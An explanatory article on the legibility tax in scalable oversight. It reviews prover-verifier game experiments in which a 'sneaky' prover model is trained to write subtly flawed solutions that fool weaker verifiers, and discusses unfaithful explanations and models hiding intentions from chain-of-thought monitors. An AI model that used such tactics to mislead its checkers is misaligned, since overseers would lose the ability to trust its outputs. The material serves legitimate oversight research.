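# The legibility tax and correct answers that resist checkable explanation

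## What it means for an answer to be checkable, and what checking can cost

The legibility tax is the accuracy an AI model loses when its developers train it to give answers that a person or a weaker system can check, rather than training it only to be right. Legibility is how well that person or system can follow an answer's reasoning and spot any errors in it. The subject belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that may outperform them at the supervised task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "scalable oversight" for techniques that let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones.

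Weaker checkers have to judge the most capable model because no stronger model is available, and a stronger one would itself need checking. Asking the model to check its own work is a poor substitute. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that researchers have not yet shown that models can reliably correct themselves on general tasks using only their own feedback.

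The amount of work to check is also large. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that volume alone could overwhelm human oversight long before models write anything that experts could not understand.

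### Provers and verifiers

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a grade-school problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? The ground truth, the known right answer used to score outputs, is 45. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its final answer. Here, it could be "Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45."

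The prover is the system that gives an answer and its justification, such as a large model. The verifier is the system or person, usually weaker, that accepts or rejects what the prover submits, such as a much smaller model or a teacher marking homework. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try out answers, giving each a numerical reward, and shifting the model towards the kinds of answers that received higher rewards. For example, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) gave their problem-solving model a reward of 1 for a solution that ended in the right answer and 0 for any other, whether or not the working was readable.

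Checkability combines completeness and soundness, two terms from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies what a limited verifier can learn from a powerful prover it does not trust. Completeness means that the verifier accepts correct answers that come with an honest justification, as when the teacher reads the two steps above and marks 45 right. Soundness means that the verifier rejects incorrect answers, however persuasive the argument. For example, a sound verifier rejects a solution to the same problem, published by OpenAI, whose working is tidy until it gives 5 × 9 as 36.

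*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied these ideas to machine learning with a picture puzzle. The verifier decides whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the prover always argues that it does. Through training, the prover learned to send the coordinates of a spot in the image, and the verifier learned to inspect that spot. The verifier finds the plus at once if there is one, and otherwise rejects the claim, even though the prover sends it to the most convincing patch available. Inspecting one patch takes far less work than searching the whole image. Most proposals for scalable oversight rely on checking being easier than solving in this way.

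Kim and Lee define completeness and soundness using v(x, z), the verifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that solution z to problem x is correct. Completeness requires v = 1 on every problem where the prover's own solution is correct. Soundness requires v = 0 for every incorrect solution that any prover could submit. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which measured the legibility tax on grade-school mathematics, used a stricter definition of completeness, under which the prover must solve every problem correctly and also convince the verifier. Kim and Lee object that a model can get some problems wrong and still give perfectly checkable proofs on the rest. This distinction matters when measuring what is lost to checking, because otherwise a model's wrong answers and a verifier's rejections of correct answers would count as the same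 failure. In practice nobody expects the prover or verifier to be perfect, and Kirchner and colleagues settle for high acceptance of correct solutions and low acceptance of wrong ones, tested against a limited set of attacks.

A correct answer may or may not be checkable. People easily recognise a particular face but struggle to explain why it belongs to that person, and Kirchner and colleagues give this as one example of a domain their method would not suit. Correct answers can also be hard to check in plain arithmetic, where their model's working became largely unintelligible when it was rewarded only for right answers. The clearly written solution that ends in 36 is wrong but easy to check, so its error does little harm.

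### Three places where the cost can fall

When a developer rewards a prover model for convincing a verifier as well as for being right, the model may fail problems that it would otherwise have solved. This loss of accuracy is the legibility tax, which Kim and Lee put at 20 percentage points in the 2024 experiment, with accuracy of 60% instead of 80%.

Rejection cost is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, or that the system withholds, because the verifier cannot confirm them. Anyone who acts only on accepted answers cannot use these, even if the model is as good as ever.

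Finally, checking takes computing and human hours, both to write justifications and to read them. More effort does not always mean fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues analyse a reviewer who puts a series of checks to a model, rejects its claim at the first failure, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Suppose each check, if done properly, exposes a false claim half the time, and the reviewer does 95% of checks properly. By their formula, a false claim survives one check with probability at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. Five checks lower that bound to about 4%, and eight to about 0.6%. But a reviewer's mistake can also lead to the rejection of a true claim. Even if the model answers every question adequately, a true claim is guaranteed only a 77% chance of acceptance (0.95⁵) with five checks, and 66% with eight. A tired reviewer makes more mistakes, which raises the bound for false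 claims and lowers the guaranteed chance for true ones.

### A hundred questions

This invented example shows the drawbacks of checking separately. A developer trains system A only to give correct answers, and system B to give answers that are both correct and checkable. Each system answers the same 100 questions, and a checker accepts or rejects each answer. The developer also tries a strict checker on system A's answers, which rejects any answer with a step it cannot confirm.

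| | Correct | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Accuracy | Precision among accepted | Rejection cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary checker | 90 | 66 | 6 | 90% | 60/66 = 91% | 30/90 = 33% |
| A, strict checker | 90 | 40 | 0 | 90% | 40/40 = 100% | 50/90 = 56% |
| B, ordinary checker | 80 | 80 | 4 | 80% | 76/80 = 95% | 4/80 = 5% |

The legibility tax is ten percentage points, the difference between 90% and 80%. A developer who reports accuracy will say that A is better, one who reports precision will recommend A with the strict checker, and one who reports rejection cost will choose B. The number of correct answers that reach a user is 60, 40 and 76, respectively. The strict checker may still be the right choice if a single wrong answer could bring down a bridge, but we can't determine that from the table.

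High precision can also make a checker look better than it is. With the ordinary checker, 91% of A's accepted answers are right, but 90% of A's answers were right to begin with. The checker accepted 60 of the 90 correct answers and 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. With B, it accepted 95% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Anil and colleagues link completeness to recall, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts (100% minus the rejection cost), and soundness to precision. However, their soundness condition requires that no prover could spoil the precision, and a good score with one accurate, non-adversarial prover is far from enough to show that.

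Published scores show the same reversal. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On this set, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Across all the questions, o4-mini was more accurate by two points, but on the questions each model answered, it was right 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 46%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that guessing is the best strategy whenever a benchmark scores "I don't know" as a failure, and they find that the great majority of popular benchmarks do so. In these results the models themselves chose when to decline, but the same arithmetic applies when a verifier withholds answers.

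All of these figures depend on knowing the right answers. Where nobody knows them, an organisation can count the answers it rejects but cannot tell how many were correct. The loss from rejecting correct answers is therefore hardest to measure on the difficult questions where people most want a stronger system's help.

### Where the term comes from

Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 blog post by their co-author Jan Leike, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, for the phrase "legibility tax", but the word "legibility" does not occur in the post. The post is about the alignment tax, which is any additional cost of aligning an AI system (getting it to do what people intend). Leike divides it into performance taxes, where the aligned model does worse than an unaligned baseline; development taxes, such as researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback; and time-to-deployment taxes,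 the delay before a pretrained model is ready for release.

The legibility tax is a performance tax in this scheme. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model scores Z′, with Z′ less than Z, the aligned model has a performance tax on that capability. Leike also measures the tax as the extra computing the aligned model needs at the time of use to score Z. A model that must always make two attempts and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Rejection cost has a rough counterpart in the post, since Leike suggests that refusing legitimate requests may be another performance tax. The effort of justification could fall under any of the three headings.

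According to Leike, how much a tax matters depends on the setting. In a competitive market, a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive because customers can move to a rival. For AI systems that do alignment research, a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable under some assumptions about the total amount of work, because the aim is to solve a problem and no rival is selling the same thing.

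### Checking an answer and explaining a model

A legible answer need not reveal how the model found it. Someone who guesses the solution to an equation can still prove that it works by substituting it back. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a checker establish whether the solution is correct, from explainability, which tries to give an account of the model's reasoning, right or wrong. An answer can have either property without the other.

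Zhang and colleagues call the second aim "verifiability without transparency". They prefer it because earlier research they review found that a model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it produced that answer, and that a chain of thought can leave out factors that biased the answer. A plausible account of the model's thinking is therefore a weak reason to accept its answer, and a step the user can test is a better one, regardless of who or what produced the step.

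Some readers want to see the process that actually produced the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats reading a chain of thought as a way to catch misbehaviour, and a polished justification written for a verifier would be of little use for that. Kirchner and colleagues themselves worry that pressure on the chain of thought could limit a model's accuracy and make it more likely to hide its intentions.

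### When the honest justification is long

In Zhang and colleagues' running example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. Two entries can prove the claim false, such as Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, but no two entries can prove it true. The organiser has a list of J requirements, draws one at random in each round, and compares it with the records. A faulty schedule passes each round with probability at most 1 − 1/J, so a longer list makes each pass weaker evidence.

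Suppose the organiser makes no mistakes and will tolerate a 5% risk of accepting a faulty schedule. A list of 20 requirements then takes 59 passed checks, and a list of 200 takes 598. (Reading the whole list would take less work, at 20 and 200 comparisons, but that work also grows with the list.) An organiser with time for 100 checks accepts the small schedule but rejects the large one by default when time runs out, even though the model was right that neither has conflicts.

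Sometimes there is a simpler schedule that the model could have looked for. If no speaker appears twice and every session has its own room, for example, nobody needs to compare sessions. In other cases, only a long argument can honestly justify the answer. A checker who accepts long arguments without scrutinising them takes a different risk, since some are obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. This leaves open whether demanding checkability penalises correct answers because they are complex, or only because nobody has yet found the short justification that they have.

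## A model trained to convince a weaker checker on grade-school mathematics

The first measurement of the legibility tax used grade-school arithmetic word problems. Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model to solve them in a way that a much smaller model could check, separately trained the same model only to get them right, and compared the results. They adapted the plus-sign game of Anil and colleagues.

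### Why the verifier has to commit first

In the 2021 game, the verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers "yes", so their interests conflict only when the true answer is no. Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of this game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem, and found that most of them fail.

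If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to whatever the prover's messages reveal, so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, it can settle on that problem's answer and never learn to check anything. If both commit at once, before seeing the problem, a good method of proof is a stable outcome, but so is a stalemate in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither can set up a method of proof alone. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, these faults disappear, and the stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound ones. Game theorists call such an outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader picks its best strategy given that the follower will make its best reply.

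A verifier may score well in training without checking the claims, because it has learned a "tell", a quirk of the prover's messages that happens to accompany false claims. To rule this out, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. In the plus-sign task the verifier still rejected the false claims, and it rejected nearly all of them when the researchers optimised the messages directly. Another verifier, whose prover had always cooperated with it during training, rejected none. A checker trained without a dishonest prover may therefore have no soundness, which is why the later experiment includes one.

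### One round of training

In the plus-sign game the prover has a single answer to defend, but a word problem has many possible answers, so the prover has to find one as well as argue for it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore had the verifier judge whole solutions and gave the prover two roles. The helpful role is to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role is to write incorrect ones that do. One model plays both, and a passage in its instructions sets the role. In the sneaky role, the model is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and warned that it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

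Both models came from the GPT-4 family. According to OpenAI, pretraining the prover took about a thousand times as much computing as pretraining the verifier. The researchers added 100,000 problems written with ChatGPT to a public set of grade-school problems, then trained the two models on separate halves of the combined set.

Each round begins by training the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that it learns to score the correct one above the incorrect one. In the first round, all the solutions come from the starting model. Later rounds add solutions from the provers of every earlier round, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each. The prover and verifier both start afresh each round, while the collection of solutions grows. Because the verifier learns to rank solutions and has no pass mark, the experiment can measure a legibility tax but not a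 rejection cost.

The prover then trains by reinforcement learning, with its role drawn at random. Correct solutions suit the helpful role, and incorrect ones suit the sneaky role. The reward that worked best depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch of solutions that the prover wrote to that problem in that role. If V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ for a solution that suits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1, whether the solution is right or wrong.

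This invented batch of four solutions, with an average score of 0.6, shows the effect:

| Solution | Final answer | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1.4 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| B | wrong | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| C | right | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| D | wrong | 0.0 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover earns less for solution C, which is correct, than for solution B, which is wrong but looks more plausible to the verifier. This reward gives the prover no incentive to keep a correct method that the verifier scores below average, which is one way a legibility tax could arise.

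Kirchner and colleagues rewarded convincingness ahead of correctness because training went better that way. They also tried the reverse, giving a solution the verifier's score if it suited the role and a flat −2 if it didn't. The two roles then drifted into different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can then learn to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics, which is the "tell" problem again. With the preferred reward, the classifier could separate the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

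The round ends once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Those wrong solutions go into the verifier's next training set, so the sneaky prover has to learn a new way to fool the verifier.

### The theorem and what real models break

Kirchner and colleagues prove a counterpart of the 2021 result for their own game. They assume that a prover always earns more for a solution that suits its role than for one that does not, and that among solutions that suit its role, it earns more for a more convincing one. Under these conditions, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they form part of an equilibrium in which the verifier leads.

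The main step of the proof shows that no wrong solution can convince the verifier at equilibrium. The verifier makes no mistakes on the solutions it receives there. If some other wrong solution could convince it, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to that solution, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Language models are a small subset of such rules, and they produce their answers partly at random. Training is also not guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently, since neural networks can settle into a state that is only locally stable. The preferred reward breaks the first condition, as solutions B and C show. The proof also relies on a verifier that can reach zero error, which a weak verifier may be unable to do. The theorem is therefore a reason to try this form of training, but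 the evidence that it works has to come from the experiment.

### Training for correct answers only

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The prover became highly accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although their final answers were still correct. After about 8,000 training steps, the solutions reached the maximum permitted length and accuracy dropped sharply.

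To test how this affected human checkers, the researchers recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and nobody told them whether their judgements were right. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would have scored 50%. After dropping four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

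The contractors reliably distinguished the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from 3,000 and 7,000 steps into training that rewarded only correctness, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was steepest on problems that the model itself could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

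The researchers left out problems on which a prover's sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, so the scores cover problems the model solves only some of the time and are little guide to those it always solves. The instructions also asked contractors to judge the working, whereas the paper defines a correct solution by its final answer alone. A contractor who rejected bad working that happened to end in the right number may therefore have been marked wrong. That would make the unintelligible solutions look worse than they were to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, though the contractor was correct by the standard of anyone who wants to check the argument.

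### Half of the gain in accuracy

The contractors found solutions easier to judge when the prover had trained against the verifier. Over successive rounds they judged its helpful solutions more accurately and quickly, and by the end they did as well as they had with the starting model. Its solutions in earlier rounds must therefore have been harder to judge than the starting model's. This prover ended up much more accurate at solving problems than the starting model, but less accurate than the correctness-only prover.

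Kirchner and colleagues give the accuracies only on a chart, so the figures of 60% and 80% come from Kim and Lee. OpenAI stated that the method kept half of the gain in accuracy. The two figures fit that statement if the starting model scored about 40%, which is within the chart's range of 30% to 90%. At these accuracies, the checkable prover got 40 of every 100 problems wrong, twice as many as the other model.

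Kim and Lee also repeated the experiment with small public models, using one with 7 billion parameters as the prover and one with 1.5 billion as the verifier. The loss was larger:

| Experiment | Starting model | Checkable prover | Correctness-only prover | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | about 40% (inferred) | about 60% | about 80% | about half |
| Kim and Lee | 9.6% | 22.3% | 57.0% | 27% |

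The replication differs from the original in several ways, including giving the sneaky prover the right answer to speed up training and using a different reinforcement learning method. It also has no human study, so nobody knows whether its checkable prover, which lost 35 points, became more legible. The replication still makes it less likely that the original gap was a quirk of one company's models, though the size of the gap evidently depends a good deal on the models and training details.

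### How weak the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, measured by its pretraining compute as a fraction of the prover's. Training went much the same way when that fraction was between a thousandth and about a sixtieth. It failed in different ways above and below that range.

A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was too weak to be useful. Training became unstable and produced provers that were neither accurate nor legible. Given the problem about Shawna's father, one of them wrote at length about introducing "useful notations", turned the ages into dollars and answered 385. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier below some level of ability cannot check solutions, so the prover learns to produce whatever the verifier happens to score highly.

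When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over successive rounds, and the provers were accurate but hard to follow. The researchers suggest this happened because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model very similar to itself. They also say poor settings could explain the failures at both extremes of verifier size, since they tuned the mixture of training solutions for only one size.

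Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers attacked each one with newly trained provers that had only the sneaky role, under three different rewards. After the opening round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Against verifiers with a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with more time or a different method might still succeed, so these results show that the verifiers became harder to fool but don't establish soundness.

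This is a difficulty for scalable oversight, because the checker cannot be too far behind the model it checks, and the gap will widen if the strongest models keep improving while human checkers do not. A thousandfold difference in compute was manageable on grade-school mathematics, but there is no reason to expect that it would be on harder problems.

### Flaws that become harder to spot

The sneaky prover's early solutions were often absurd. One, to a problem about unsold glasses of lemonade, included speculation about pressure from the seller's relatives before reaching a wrong answer. Later flaws were smaller and harder to notice. In a round 3 example that OpenAI published, the prover makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times. It then multiplies correctly to get 15 for Shawna's age and 75 for her father's, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the first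 line of working with the question.

Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of these solutions for validity. The average rating rose from round to round, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. So GPT-4 could still detect the flaw, but more and more of the working around it was sound.

It is less certain that people also found the later flaws harder to spot. According to the paper's summary they did, but the evidence comes from an early pilot that its authors call potentially flawed. Ten contractors, with a minute per solution, worked through the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was fairly high at first and then fell. Fatigue could explain the fall, although practice should have made them more accurate. The same pilot produced the human results for the equal-sized verifier and for a prover rewarded only for convincing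 the verifier, whose solutions became no easier for people to judge. The main study, which randomised the order and capped each contractor's time at four hours, covers only the starting model, the correctness-only prover and the helpful prover. The claim that checkability training keeps honest solutions legible to people therefore has much better support than the claim that it produces deceptions people miss.

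### What else could explain the gap

The 20-point gap is between two training runs that differed in more than checkability, and Kirchner and colleagues say it may exaggerate the tax. Their prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same piece of writing. A person who had to solve every problem without rough work would presumably do worse too. Kim and Lee also say that the lack of reasoning before the proof may be the main cause, and both teams suggest leaving the explanation to a separately trained model.

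The shared weights may be another cause. The same network learned to produce right answers in one role and wrong answers in the other, and the helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that sharing weights may explain this decline. The contractors saw solutions from the last checkpoint of each round, after the decline had begun. A helpful prover with its own weights might have done better, but the paper reports no such run.

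The size of the gap also depends on when training stops. Stopping the correctness-only run earlier, when its solutions were less accurate and easier to read, would have narrowed the gap, but the authors knew of no principled way to choose that point. The checkable prover's rounds ended based on the sneaky prover's progress, and the checkable prover's accuracy was still improving in the later rounds. A fairer comparison would plot accuracy against legibility throughout each method's training, showing how accurate each can be at a given level of legibility.

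In this study, a solution is legible only if a contractor can judge it in 45 seconds. The solutions from the model trained only for correctness were long, and length alone makes a hurried reader less accurate. Contractors might have judged some of them correctly in five minutes, although that seems unlikely for the unintelligible ones.

These results come from a single dataset, which the authors describe as relatively easy, with fairly standard solutions. It is hard to know which way this biases the result. Harder problems may involve more useful reasoning that a small verifier cannot follow, so the tax could grow. But orderly working may also help more on harder problems, in which case the tax could shrink or disappear.

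### Later evidence on correctness-only training

Other work has since confirmed that rewarding only the answer can make a model's reasoning harder to read. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with one reward for correct answers and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. This is also a small legibility tax, although keeping to one language is much less demanding than convincing a sceptical checker.

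Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found no such loss. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 puzzle-like tasks and tested whether another model could work out the trained model's answer from its reasoning, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. When they rewarded only correctness, this measure fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. In matrix puzzles, for example, the reasoning shrank to a vague plan that left out the intermediate matrices, even as accuracy improved. When they added the measure to the reward, the reasoning became much easier to use and accuracy stayed about the same.

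They could also raise both at once. On eight tasks where the reasoning had been least informative, they first trained the model to imitate worked explanations from a stronger model, then rewarded it for correct answers. With the larger sets of explanations, accuracy ended at roughly 50% to 63%, compared with about 30% without them. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* counts such a gain as a negative tax, but some of it must come from what the stronger model taught, so legibility can't explain all of it.

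These results show that a legibility tax is not inevitable, but the requirement was easier to meet than the one in the 2024 experiment. Yu and colleagues deliberately used a strong model to read the reasoning, and no sneaky prover tried to mislead it. On their measure, a wrong solution scores as well as a right one if it leads clearly to its answer. Their reward therefore encourages complete working without testing whether it is sound, and the tax may come from requiring soundness.

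Comparisons between finished models give a weaker hint of a trade-off. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and gave weaker models progressively longer portions of them to finish. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the weaker models less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, although Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for helpfulness and third for accuracy. The models differ in far more than legibility, so the correlation cannot show what any one of them would lose by becoming easier to follow.

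### Problems that all have short solutions

A child can solve any of the problems in the 2024 experiment in a few lines, and another child can check the solution. The experiment therefore cannot show that some correct answers lack a short justification. When the correctness-only prover wrote a page of unintelligible text that ended with the right number, a short, readable solution existed, but the reward did not encourage the model to write it. Similarly, *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes models that reached high accuracy on mathematics with reasoning that was full of nonsensical tokens but usually still contained a small amount of legible working towards the solution.

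The same is true of the accuracy that the checkable prover lost. The problems that only the correctness-only prover could solve also had checkable solutions, which the checkable prover missed. The 20-point loss therefore comes from this training method, and a better method could in principle have avoided it.

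## Solving first and explaining afterwards

The prover in the 2024 experiment had to find an answer and justify it in a single piece of writing. Kim and Lee divide this work between two models. They train a solver solely for correct answers, then freeze it and train a second model, the translator, to restate the solver's working so that a weak verifier can check it. Training the translator cannot make the frozen solver less accurate.

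### What the translator has to do

Kim and Lee's definition of completeness, unlike that of Kirchner and colleagues, does not require every answer to be correct. A translator that repeats its solver's mistakes can therefore be perfectly checkable, even if the solver is right only half the time.

The translator must also be "faithful", which here means only that its final answer matches the solver's. A translation can use a completely different method from the solver's and still be faithful, but it is unfaithful if it corrects the solver's wrong answer.

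The training game resembles the earlier one, but a faithful role replaces the helpful one. Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier commits to its strategy first, the equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. Their proof has to cover a case that did not arise in the 2024 proof, in which the solver is wrong and the faithful translator therefore argues for a wrong answer. The verifier has to reject that translator's work too.

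The theorem assumes that a more convincing proof always earns the translator more. In practice Kim and Lee change the reward so that the translator earns nothing for convincing proofs of the solver's wrong answers. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and they rescale the verifier's four scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version that changes the solver's answer loses 2 points, and so does one that scores 0 or less. In the faithful role, a version that scores above 0 earns its score if the solver was right and loses the same amount if the solver was wrong. In this invented batch, all four versions keep the solver's answer:

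| Rescaled score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| +1.3 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.0 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, a very convincing proof earns a lower reward than a mildly convincing one, as intended. But an unconvincing proof earns the lowest reward, although the translator should ideally write one for a wrong answer. This happens in every batch, because none of the four rescaled scores can reach 2. The training method compares each proof's reward with the average of the other three. For the most convincing proof that average is −1.4, slightly below its own reward, so training slightly encourages even this proof of the wrong answer. The reward therefore does little to expose the solver's mistakes, and the verifier has to catch them.

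### A tax of one problem in a thousand

Kim and Lee used Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat as both solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, from Alibaba, as the verifier. They took 16,000 training problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of grade-school word problems, and ran eight rounds of training. They then tested the models on 1,024 other problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers (calculated) |
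|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% | 98 |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% | 584 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% | 583 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% | 228 |

On these figures the legibility tax is about one problem with a translator and about 356 with ordinary training.

The comparison favours the translator, however. The solver can write up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) of working before the translator writes its proof, while the ordinary prover has to start on its proof at once. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference may be a main cause of the tax. If it is, an ordinary prover with room for rough work might recover much of the lost accuracy without a translator. They leave that experiment for future work, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement comes from separating the two aims.

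### How many correct answers does the verifier accept?

A translator that matches the solver's answers automatically preserves the solver's accuracy. Kim and Lee include the solver's final answer in the translator's instructions and tell the translator to end with it. A program that copied the answer below a random paragraph would score the full 57.0%. The translator matched the solver 99.8% of the time, which shows that it copies reliably but doesn't measure whether anyone can check its work.

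We would need to know how many of the 583 correct answers and 441 wrong ones the verifier accepts to determine that, and Kim and Lee report neither. They plot the verifier's average scores over the first two rounds, which show the sneaky translator taking longer to catch up in the second round. That suggests a more robust verifier, but average scores don't show how many answers it accepts. Even if a verifier accepted all 228 of the ordinary prover's correct answers, the decoupled system would deliver more correct answers as long as its verifier accepted over 39% of the 583.

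Even 39% may be too much to expect on harder questions. Zhang and colleagues had one model defend its answers while another questioned it, using 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. With a GPT model answering and a Gemini model checking, the checker accepted 73.5% of the correct initial answers unchanged and 36.9% of the wrong ones. With two Anthropic models, Sonnet answering and Haiku checking, the checker accepted 25.0% of the correct answers and 32.1% of the wrong ones, so acceptance did not indicate that an answer was right. They suggest that the checker may have lacked the knowledge to test difficult claims.

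Kim and Lee publish sample translations but did not ask people to judge them. They observe that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured. In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Before training, the translator wrote five wordy steps, the last of which added 42 and 126 to get 168. By round 8 it left out the addition, writing only that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 3 × 42 = 126, followed by "Answer: 168". The sneaky translation from the same round contains the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer, so a reader who followed only the working would find the wrong answer better supported than the right one.

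This is one example, and most readers could work out the missing sum. But training cannot penalise the omission, because the labels depend only on the final answer. If a translation reaches 168 by a faulty argument, the verifier is still trained to accept it.

### Separate training without a separate translator

There is independent evidence that the two aims interfere with each other when a single reward covers both. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write reasoning that other models could follow. They cut a model's reasoning off at a quarter, half and three quarters of its length and asked three "listener" models to finish it. The first model earned a reward for each listener that reached the same answer, right or wrong.

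The researchers tried two ways of adding correctness. One was to include it in the same reward. The other was to train for the listeners first and then teach the model correct answers in a separate stage, which applied no direct training signal to the text of the reasoning. They tested two models of about 14 billion parameters on four sets of reasoning puzzles. These are simple averages of the published accuracies:

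| Training | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Listeners only | 48.1% | 49.3% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 50.6% |
| Listeners first, then correctness | 53.0% | 53.0% |

Models trained with the combined reward did worse than untrained models, while those trained in separate stages improved. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that separate training avoids the usual loss of accuracy, but this is true only relative to the untrained models. Models trained in separate stages still scored 1.0 and 1.6 points lower than models trained only for correctness, though the gap was about 4 points with the combined reward.

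These figures support Kim and Lee's basic idea in models much more capable than Llama 2. They don't show that the resulting explanations are sound, since nobody trained a model to mislead the listeners.

### When the explanation is not the reason

A translator can write a tidy justification that is unrelated to how the solver got its answer. This is harmless for the library problem, because writing out 42 + 126 = 168 proves the answer however the solver found it.

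Whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer matters when the explanation falls short of proof. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses pneumonia because the X-ray carries the label of a ward for pneumonia patients, and a translator justifies the diagnosis by describing shadows on the lung. A doctor who cannot confirm the shadows may conclude from this that the model reads X-rays well, and trust it on the next one, which has no label. The match between explanation and reasoning also matters when the reader is looking for signs of misbehaviour.

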